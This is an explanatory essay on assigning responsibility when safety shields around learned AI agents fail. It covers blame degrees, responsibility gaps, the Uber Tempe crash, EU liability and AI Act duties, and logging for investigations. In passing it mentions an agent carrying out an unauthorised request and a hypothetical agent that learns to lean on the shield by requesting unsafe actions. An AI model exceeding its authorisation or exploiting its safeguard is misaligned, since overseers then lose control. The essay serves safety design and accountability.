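Suppose the designer of the junction's central shield believes there is a 2 per cent chance that its specification has missed a hazard that will cause a collision, such as a vehicle rolling backwards. If the hazard is real, the decision to release the shield has a degree of responsibility of 1, and otherwise it has a degree of 0. The blame for releasing it is therefore 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02. Three months later, a near miss raises the designer's estimate to 10 per cent. Leaving the shield unchanged is a new decision, with blame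 0.10. The original release still has blame 0.02, because the designer did not have this evidence at the time.

If blame depends only on what a designer believed, a designer who never looks for gaps may escape it by sincerely believing there are none. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 relative to what the doctor believed, but high relative to what a doctor should have known and checked. For shields, the evidence a designer should have known and checked includes incident reports, hazard analyses and alarms from the model monitor. If a competent review would have put the chance of a missed hazard at 10 per cent, a critic can reasonably use that figure to calculate blame, whatever the designer believed.

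These numbers leave out much of what matters in judging a person. A 2 per cent chance of a scratched bumper gives the same figure as a 2 per cent chance of a death. Chockler and Halpern deliberately omit intentions and available alternatives. They note that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging his decision morally also requires considering what else he could have done. Similarly, a shield designer who had no better specification available and one who skipped an easy test could both have blame of 0.02.

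People's judgements also depend on what they regard as normal, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) adds this factor to the definition of a cause. Learned agents often propose unsafe actions, and shields usually block them. When a collision occurs, the shield's failure is the unusual event, so observers may treat it as the cause even though the agents' unsafe proposals were also necessary.

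### The argument that responsibility moves to the designer

Philosophers took up responsibility for learning machines because they feared that no human would be responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that people are responsible only for what they can control and know enough about. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible if it works as specified, and the manufacturer if it does not. In Matthias's view, this division fails for learning machines because neither party can predict what the machine will do. He imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour and missing an important meeting.

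The philosopher Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion in 2007 about autonomous weapons. As *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) summarises the argument, responsibility must fall on the developers, the user or the machine. But the developers and the user often lack control over an autonomous machine, and it makes no sense to hold the machine morally responsible.

A shield weakens the claim that nobody has control. Suppose the lift has a shield that guarantees an answer to every call within five minutes. The manufacturer can then predict the longest wait without predicting anything else the lift will learn. If someone waits half an hour, the lift has departed from its specification, and Matthias's traditional rule makes the manufacturer responsible. This suggests a general argument:

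1. The shield could have prevented the harm.
2. Whoever could have prevented a harm is responsible for it, if they are capable of being responsible for anything.
3. A shield is not capable of being responsible for anything.
4. The shield's designer determined what it would do, by choosing its specification, its environment model and its response to a rejected action.
5. If a device cannot be responsible, responsibility for what it fails to prevent passes to whoever determined its behaviour, provided they knew or should have known of the danger.
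6. The designer knew or should have known of the danger, and is therefore responsible for the harm.

The claim that shields cannot be responsible is hard to dispute, though the law can treat a machine as a person for some purposes. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that legal personhood may be useful when an agent keeps operating after its owner has died, or when its owner hides behind anonymous companies. A shield with legal personhood could hold money to compensate victims, but it still could not explain why its specification left out a hazard.

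The claim that the designer determined the shield's behaviour is strongest for a fixed shield computed from a written model. It is weaker for a shield that learns its model from experience, because the designer may be unable to predict which actions the shield will block, and Matthias's problem then applies to the shield too.

Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that the designer is responsible. Responsibility has moved only if the other parties are no longer responsible, and nothing in the argument supports that.

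### Objections and replies

When a shielded agent does harm, responsibility may lie with the developer who supplied the policy that proposed the action, or with the company that chose to use the agent. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI agent that carried out an unauthorised request. It asks whether the fault lies with the agent, the framework developers who gave it unrestricted access to a computer's command line, or the company that trained the model. The paper leaves the question open, and a shield would have added another candidate.

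An agent's developer might reply that relying on a shield is as reasonable as relying on a car's brakes. This is a good reply if the developer knew what the shield covered and had grounds to trust it, but not if the developer knew that the agent had learned to request an open valve at every step because the shield always closed it in time. A defensible version of the argument is therefore that building a shield makes its designer more responsible, but makes others less responsible only where they reasonably relied on it.

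Harms outside the specification are a harder case. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to gallop because it saves battery power, and then runs into a small child. A shield that only stops the pet from falling down stairs could not have prevented the injury, so the argument does not apply. However, somebody decided that protection against falls was enough for a robot in a family home. A supplier who was hired only to prevent falls and made that limit clear has a good excuse, but the person who approved the robot for homes with children does not if a competent review would have identified the danger.

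The argument is strongest when the shield intervenes wrongly. Suppose a learned agent is driving safely, but a badly written rule makes the car stop suddenly for a plastic bag, and the car behind runs into it. The shield replaced the agent's safe action with a harmful one, so even people who think a failure to act is never a cause can accept that the shield's action was a cause. The agent's developer has a strong excuse, and attention should turn to whoever wrote and approved the rule. The driver behind may share responsibility if they were following too closely.

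Responsibility is harder to assign when operators set the shield's parameters. Matthias describes an operating manual as transferring control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it tells the operator what the machine will do. By the same reasoning, responsibility for a parameter passes to operators only if they know what it does and can set it correctly. A plant's engineers can measure a new pump's maximum inflow and enter it, but a driver cannot measure how hard a car will brake on ice. A manufacturer that asked drivers to enter this figure would be assigning them responsibility without giving them control.

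The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Commentators have applied the idea to the safety driver in the fatal Uber crash of 2018. A shield can create the same problem if it hands control to a person with one second to react, or if it requires someone to approve hundreds of rule changes a day. In such cases, a record that a human approved the action is weak evidence that the human was in control.

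Shield designers can also become crumple zones, taking the blame for harm they had little power to prevent. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) cites John Danaher's warning that people who want to blame someone may look for a scapegoat when nobody is a fitting target. An engineer whose name is on a safety proof is easy to find. But if a manager refused that engineer's request for another month of testing, the engineer lacked the power that the argument attributes to designers.

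### When many people design the shield

"The shield designer" may be several groups. A safety team writes the specification, a supplier provides the flow rates, another team trains the classifier, and a manager chooses the response to a rejected action. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe the same problem in automated driving, where carmakers, software companies, drivers, regulators and licensing agencies all influence how a car behaves. Each may contribute to an avoidable crash and still have a legitimate excuse, because nobody could reasonably have predicted how their contributions would combine. This is the "problem of many hands", which also occurs in large organisations that use no AI.

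The junction calculation also applies to these people. Suppose three reviewers vote on whether to release a shield, and two objections are needed to stop it. All three approve, and the shield later fails. No reviewer could have stopped the release alone, so there is a responsibility void, and each approval has degree 1/2. If any single reviewer can veto the release, each approval has degree 1 and the void disappears, but each reviewer can still point out that either of the other two could have stopped it.

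Naumov and Tao prove that when everyone can observe the earlier decisions, a procedure has no void for any outcome exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that every possible course of the decision passes through a point where one person alone can determine the result. In one example, a dean can decide a question or pass it to a committee that votes by secret ballot. No committee member controls the result, but the dean could have decided alone and so is responsible for whatever the committee chooses. A manager who could have refused to release a shield but handed the decision to a review board is in the same position.

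Naumov and Tao report that Braham and van Hees, using a different definition of responsibility, had already proved that for a certain class of voting procedures, avoiding both voids and what they call fragmentation requires a dictator. Braham and van Hees also point out that anyone allocating responsibility must first choose the principles that determine when a person is morally responsible. Two investigators who agree on every fact about a shield can therefore reach different verdicts if they choose different principles.

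These results support giving one named person the power to refuse a release, along with the time and information to use it. Other people can still share the work and the blame. The supplier who reported a false flow rate, for example, is still responsible for the false report.

Naming someone to blame deals with only one of the four gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci identify, the culpability gap. A shield affects the other three differently:

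| Gap | What is missing | Possible effect of a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Moral accountability | people can explain their actions to one another | its log shows which rule blocked an action, but not why the agent proposed it |
| Public accountability | public bodies can explain their decisions to citizens | a contractor's choice of parameters may replace an open decision about acceptable risk |
| Active responsibility | people recognise their duties to prevent harm and act on them | developers may take less care because they expect the shield to catch mistakes |

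Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise "technical solutionism", the belief that better technology alone can close responsibility gaps. They favour "meaningful human control", designing the whole system, including its people and institutions, to respond to relevant human reasons and abilities. A shield can be part of such a system if the people who approve its rules understand them and have the authority to change them.

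The parties involved can also accept responsibility in advance. For medical AI whose reasoning nobody can inspect, Nyholm and Lang propose that they voluntarily take on some responsibility for harms that are not strictly their fault. A shield's manufacturer could promise to answer for every violation of the written specification, whatever the cause. Victims would then not have to work out whether the model or the sensor was at fault. The promise would not cover harms that the specification leaves out, so someone else would have to answer for those.

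### Questions for investigating an incident

To attribute a particular harm, investigators need a record of what the agent proposed, what the shield received and decided, and what happened in the world. They also need the versions and settings in use at the time. They should answer all of the following questions, because an incident can have several causes:

1. **Did the harm violate the written specification?** Compare the specification with what actually happened, since the recorded labels may be wrong. If there was no violation, the shield may have worked exactly as intended. Find out who decided which hazards to leave out, and whether they considered this one.
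2. **Did the environment do anything that the model rules out?** Check the actual flow rates, braking limits or behaviour of other agents. If the model was wrong, find out whether it was wrong from the start or became wrong after a change.
3. **Did the labels match the facts?** Compare the readings and classifications that the shield used with independent evidence.
4. **Did the shield allow only what its specification and model permit?** Give the recorded inputs to a separate checking program. A different answer suggests a fault in the shield's code or in the hardware that ran it.
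5. **Did people operate the system as approved?** Check that the shield was on, that it started in its winning region and that no action could bypass it. Check who set the parameters and how they responded to alarms.
6. **What did the agent propose?** A worst-case shield should stop any proposal that could lead to a violation, so the agent alone cannot explain one. Its behaviour still matters in judging its developer, and it may be the main explanation if the shield relied on an error rate measured with a different agent.
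7. **Who could have corrected each fault, and what should they have known?** Look for people who had the authority and the time to act, not just those whose names appear in the log.

The agent comes late in the list because its behaviour is usually the most conspicuous part of an incident, and investigators who start there may stop too soon. If a worst-case shield's specification was violated, investigators who find no fault in the model, labels, code or operation have missed something. If the shield allows some risk, there may be no fault to find, and investigators then need to establish who accepted that level of risk and whether the people exposed to it had any say.

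Suppose the water tank overflows. A maintenance team installed the stronger pump, which delivers 3 litres a second, but did not update the shield. The level gauge also reads 1 litre too low. The agent asked to open the valve when the gauge showed 94 litres, and the shield allowed it. The true level was 95, and after three seconds at full flow it would have reached 104.

The overflow violated the specification, the pump exceeded the model's limit, and the gauge gave a false label. The code worked correctly, because it permits opening the valve at a reading of 94. The agent's request was routine. But the approval had lapsed when the pump was changed, and an engineer restarted the tank without measuring the inflow or checking the gauge.

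To find out how much each fault mattered, the investigators replay the incident with one fault corrected at a time, assuming that the agent opens the valve as soon as the shield allows and the pump runs at full rate:

| Faults corrected | True level when the valve opens | Level after three seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 litres | 104 litres |
| Gauge only | 94 litres | 103 litres |
| Shield's flow rate only | 92 litres | 101 litres |
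| Both | 91 litres | 100 litres |

The gauge's supplier can truthfully say that the tank would have overflowed even with an accurate gauge, and the maintenance team can say that it would have overflowed even at the correct flow rate. Each fault therefore has degree of responsibility 1/2. The engineer could have found both faults by making the required checks, so the decision to restart without those checks has degree 1. How much blame the engineer deserves depends on whether anyone had told them about the new pump, and on whether they should have asked.

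## Assigning and recording duties in law and engineering standards

The engineer who restarted the tank skipped checks that the approval record required. Often no such record exists, and different people each weaken a safeguard, assuming that another one will hold. This happened at Uber before one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing, when a Volvo XC90 hit her at 39 miles per hour. Uber had fitted the car with its own experimental driving system, and one employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving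 System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The system switches between "vehicle", "unknown object" and "bicycle", and expects her to stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | The system plans to steer around an unknown object |
| 1.2 | The system recognises a bicycle in the car's path and suppresses braking for one second |
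| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

Uber's automated driving system discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it never detected that Herzberg was crossing. Its designers also had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect this.

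The second fault was a delay in emergency braking, which Uber added deliberately because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system held off braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After the delay, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed if this would still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it slowed the car gradually.

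The car covered about 19 metres during that second, but removing the delay alone would have achieved little. Calculated from the logged speeds, the impact speed would still have been about 35 miles per hour if the car had braked immediately within Uber's two limits, because the braking force would have built up so slowly. With the limit on build-up that Uber adopted after the crash, 20 metres per second cubed, it would have been about 23 miles per hour.

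The car also had something close to a shield in Volvo's own system, which could warn the driver and brake automatically for pedestrians. Uber's design switched this system off whenever the experimental system was driving, which Volvo had made possible. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed ideal sensors, a car with Volvo's system on avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo which system would have priority, so engineers could have solved both problems earlier.

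Uber had also weakened the remaining safeguard, the operator. About five months before the crash, it reduced the crew from two people to one, partly to run more cars. It rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing its operators. On this trip, the operator spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

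The Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's test division had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The Board also cited Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

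Polk (2019), a prosecutor from another county who reviewed the case because of a conflict of interest, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but her letter gives no detailed reasons. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was charged with negligent homicide. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program and that Uber should share the blame. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family.

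Vasquez was thus the only person convicted, although others had decided when the car would brake. US law also bars using the Board's report in a civil claim for damages, so anyone suing over such a crash has to prove from other evidence who decided what.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's revised law, *Liability for defective products* (2024), makes it easier for injured people to claim against the companies behind a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless, but the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

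The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. For a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", such as a smoke alarm, courts must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. A shield that lets through an action it exists to block is a similar case. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour, such as a learned agent, remains liable for the harm this causes.

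If a defective component makes a product defective, the injured person can claim full compensation from either the product's manufacturer or the component's. Contracts can govern how the two manufacturers then divide the amount between themselves, but they cannot limit what the injured person may claim. The component's manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the product's design or the product manufacturer's instructions.

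Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software under their control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that can still send updates generally keeps that control. It is not liable for the owner's failure to install an update it supplied.

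A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, takes on a manufacturer's liability. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee;
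- it changes the hazard, creates a new one or raises the risk.

A software update can meet these conditions, and so can an AI system's continued learning.

The directive compensates people for death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but not for purely financial loss or damage to property used only for work. It would cover a worker injured by a robot arm, but not a company whose agent pays out too many refunds or a factory whose water tank is ruined. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise states that firms selling AI agents under their own brand are liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money.

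The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the original text, which had excluded products from 9 December itself. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Member states have to pass their own laws by the same date. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing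 national law in line with it as far as they can.

The EU had also planned a separate AI liability directive, but the Commission withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left, including how to assign responsibility along the supply chain. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.

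### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets duties that apply before any harm occurs, mostly for systems it classes as high-risk. Such systems include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products or in critical infrastructure. The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to separate safety laws.

The provider of a high-risk system is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts its name on it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, override it, and stop it in a safe state. On a moving machine, the stop button should therefore trigger the fallback controller instead of just cutting the power. The deployer, the organisation using the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.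 A shield can reduce how often these people have to step in, but it does not remove the duty of human oversight.

Another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information. Companies that supply components or tools for a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Many free and open-source tools are exempt from this requirement.

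The Act defines a substantial modification slightly differently from the directive. A change counts if the provider did not plan for it in the first conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in advance and assessed at the start do not count.

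As adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk duties and August 2027 for AI in products under existing safety laws. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The date that applies to a supplier's system is the one in the Act as amended.

### When the shield and the agent come from different companies

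Suppose a manufacturer of robot arms buys a learned agent from one company and a shield from another, and the finished arm injures a factory worker. Under the Product Liability Directive, the result depends on where the defect came from:

| What went wrong | Who may be liable | Likely argument in defence |
|---|---|---|
| The shield's code allowed an action that its specification forbids | Arm manufacturer and shield supplier | Little, since the shield failed in its purpose |
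| The arm manufacturer told the shield supplier that the arm stops faster than it does | Arm manufacturer | The shield supplier followed the manufacturer's instructions |
| An update that the arm manufacturer approved gave the agent an action the shield does not check | Arm manufacturer, and the agent developer if the agent was defective | The agent developer had disclosed the new action |
| The factory installed a different agent without approval and put the arm back to work | Possibly the factory, if the change was substantial | The arm manufacturer had no control over the change |

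The hardest case is an agent that proposes a dangerous movement which the shield should have stopped. Its developer could argue that everyone knew the agent was safe only behind a shield. Courts must consider the other products that people can be expected to use with a product, so this argument might succeed if the instructions were clear. But a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a third party's mistake does not reduce a manufacturer's liability, so a developer would be unwise to count on the shield as a legal defence.

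How the AI Act applies depends partly on how the shield works. A shield that looks up each action in a table computed from people's written rules may not count as an AI system, whereas a classifier that judges text or images almost certainly does. If the arm's AI is high-risk, its provider needs a written agreement with the shield supplier for either kind of shield. The agreement should cover the assumptions in the environment model, because the supplier needs data from the arm to check them and the arm manufacturer has to see them to know which changes matter.

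### Run-time assurance in aviation and change plans in medicine

Engineering standards can divide this work more precisely than a general law. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 describes how to keep an aircraft safe when it contains a function too complex to verify by ordinary means. The standard first appeared in 2017 for drones, and its publisher later extended it to other aircraft. The design resembles the Simplex architecture, with a "recovery function" as the fallback controller. Developers must show that the safety monitor, the switch and the recovery function are reliable enough for the level of danger. They can then accept weaker evidence about the complex function.

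Uber, by contrast, relied on a person as its recovery function. It rarely monitored that person, and its system alerted them 0.2 seconds before impact. The aviation approach would have required an engineer to show that the person could take over in time.

To deal with change, the other half of the problem, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should contain a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. Any other change that would normally need approval still needs it.

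A similar plan for the water tank could authorise any pump of up to 3 litres a second. Its protocol would be the re-approval steps for a new pump. The plan would not cover a pump of 4 litres a second or a higher permitted water level.

Such a plan has legal value in Europe too, because both EU laws define a substantial modification partly by what the manufacturer foresaw. Under the directive, however, a manufacturer is still liable for a defective update to software it controls, even if it planned the update years ahead. The plan's main benefit is that someone works out the tests and limits before there is pressure to install the new version.

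### A practical division of duties

Five roles cover most of the work on a shield. One company may hold several of them, but each needs a named person:

| Role | Duties | What this person must tell the others |
|---|---|---|
| Specification owner | Decide which harms the shield must prevent, which risks to accept and which rules take priority | Hazards left out, and the reasons |
| Modeller | Measure what the environment and sensors can do, and set the margins | Every assumption, its evidence and the event that would make it false |
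| Shield supplier | Build and check the shield, its fallback controller and its log | What the guarantee covers, known faults and the time needed to intervene |
| Agent developer | Train and test the agent, and limit its actions to those the shield checks | New actions, slower decisions and any reliance on the shield |
| Operator | Keep the shield on, maintain the equipment, respond to alarms and report near misses | Repairs, changed settings and new conditions of use |

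The operator (here, the organisation that runs the system) should not pass its duties to one employee without giving that person the time and means to carry them out.

The riskiest points are where one person's work depends on another's. Before anyone disables or delays a safeguard, the modeller and the shield supplier should have to state what protection would remain, and the specification owner should then have to approve the change in writing. At Uber, this rule would have applied to disabling Volvo's automatic braking, adding the one-second delay and removing the second operator. Each decision had a reason, but together they left one distracted person as the only protection.

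The five roles also need an independent check. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to assign four kinds of responsibility for the most serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) traces these measures to good practice in other safety-critical industries. The code was not written for shields, but separating these responsibilities is useful for them too. The person who gives assurance should not report to the specification owner, and is the natural person to have the power to refuse a release. The code also requires companies to give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

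### What an intervention record must contain

An investigator should be able to feed a record into an archived copy of the shield and get the same decision. The overflow of the water tank illustrates what this takes. The gauge read 1 litre too low, and the new pump delivered 3 litres a second where the shield's model allowed 2:

| What to record | Entry for the tank | Why an investigator needs it |
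|---|---|---|
| Time, sequence number and machine | Request 5,182, tank 4, with the time to the millisecond | To order events and notice missing entries |
| Versions and settings | Agent, shield, model and specification; maximum inflow 2 litres a second | To rerun the same software |
| Raw inputs and the labels derived from them | Gauge voltage; "94 litres" | To find sensor and labelling errors |
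| The shield's internal state | Valve closed and free to open | To reproduce rules that depend on the past |
| The agent's proposal | Open the valve | To judge the agent separately from the shield |
| Permitted actions and the rule applied | Open or stay closed; opening limit 94 litres | To check the decision |
| The decision and any replacement | Allowed, no replacement | To see what the shield did |
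| The command sent and the equipment's response | "Open" sent; valve open 0.2 seconds later | To find delays and ways around the shield |
| The next measurements and model check | 97 litres after one second; a rise of 3 where the model allows 2 | To detect a false model |
| Alarms and people's responses | Alarm sent to the control room; nobody answered | To establish who knew, and when |

The shield let the agent's action through, so this entry does not strictly record an intervention. Investigators need such entries most of all, because a shield usually fails by approving an action it should have blocked. A log of only blocked actions would omit this overflow. The record must also include each time someone switches off a safeguard or changes its settings. In the Tempe crash, the Volvo module that should have recorded data on the driver-assistance systems had none, because Uber's system had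 deactivated those systems.

If a shield relies on a language model's judgement, the log should also contain the exact text the model received, the model's version, its verdict and any score or threshold, because the same question may produce a different answer later. If the shield enforces a limit on refunds, the log should contain the running total before and after each request. If one shield covers several agents, the log should contain all their proposals at that step and the rule used to choose whose action to change.

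Neither the agent nor the people under investigation should be able to alter the log. The shield can write it to separate storage and add a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous entry to each new one, so that later changes can be detected. Investigators also need independent evidence to check people's accounts. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction.

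The AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Under the Product Liability Directive, however, people generally have up to ten years after a product's release to start a claim, and 25 if an injury is slow to appear. A supplier that deletes its logs after six months may therefore have no evidence to defend itself. Courts must also presume that a product is defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence it holds, or if the product lacks a logging function the law requires, although the company can try to rebut the presumption.

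Storing every camera image for ten years would be expensive and would intrude on the privacy of the people pictured. A reasonable compromise is to keep the compact log entries for the full period and save raw data only from the minutes around an intervention, an alarm or an accident. The shield supplier should regularly replay a sample of old entries, because an investigator can do little with a log that no surviving copy of the software can replay.
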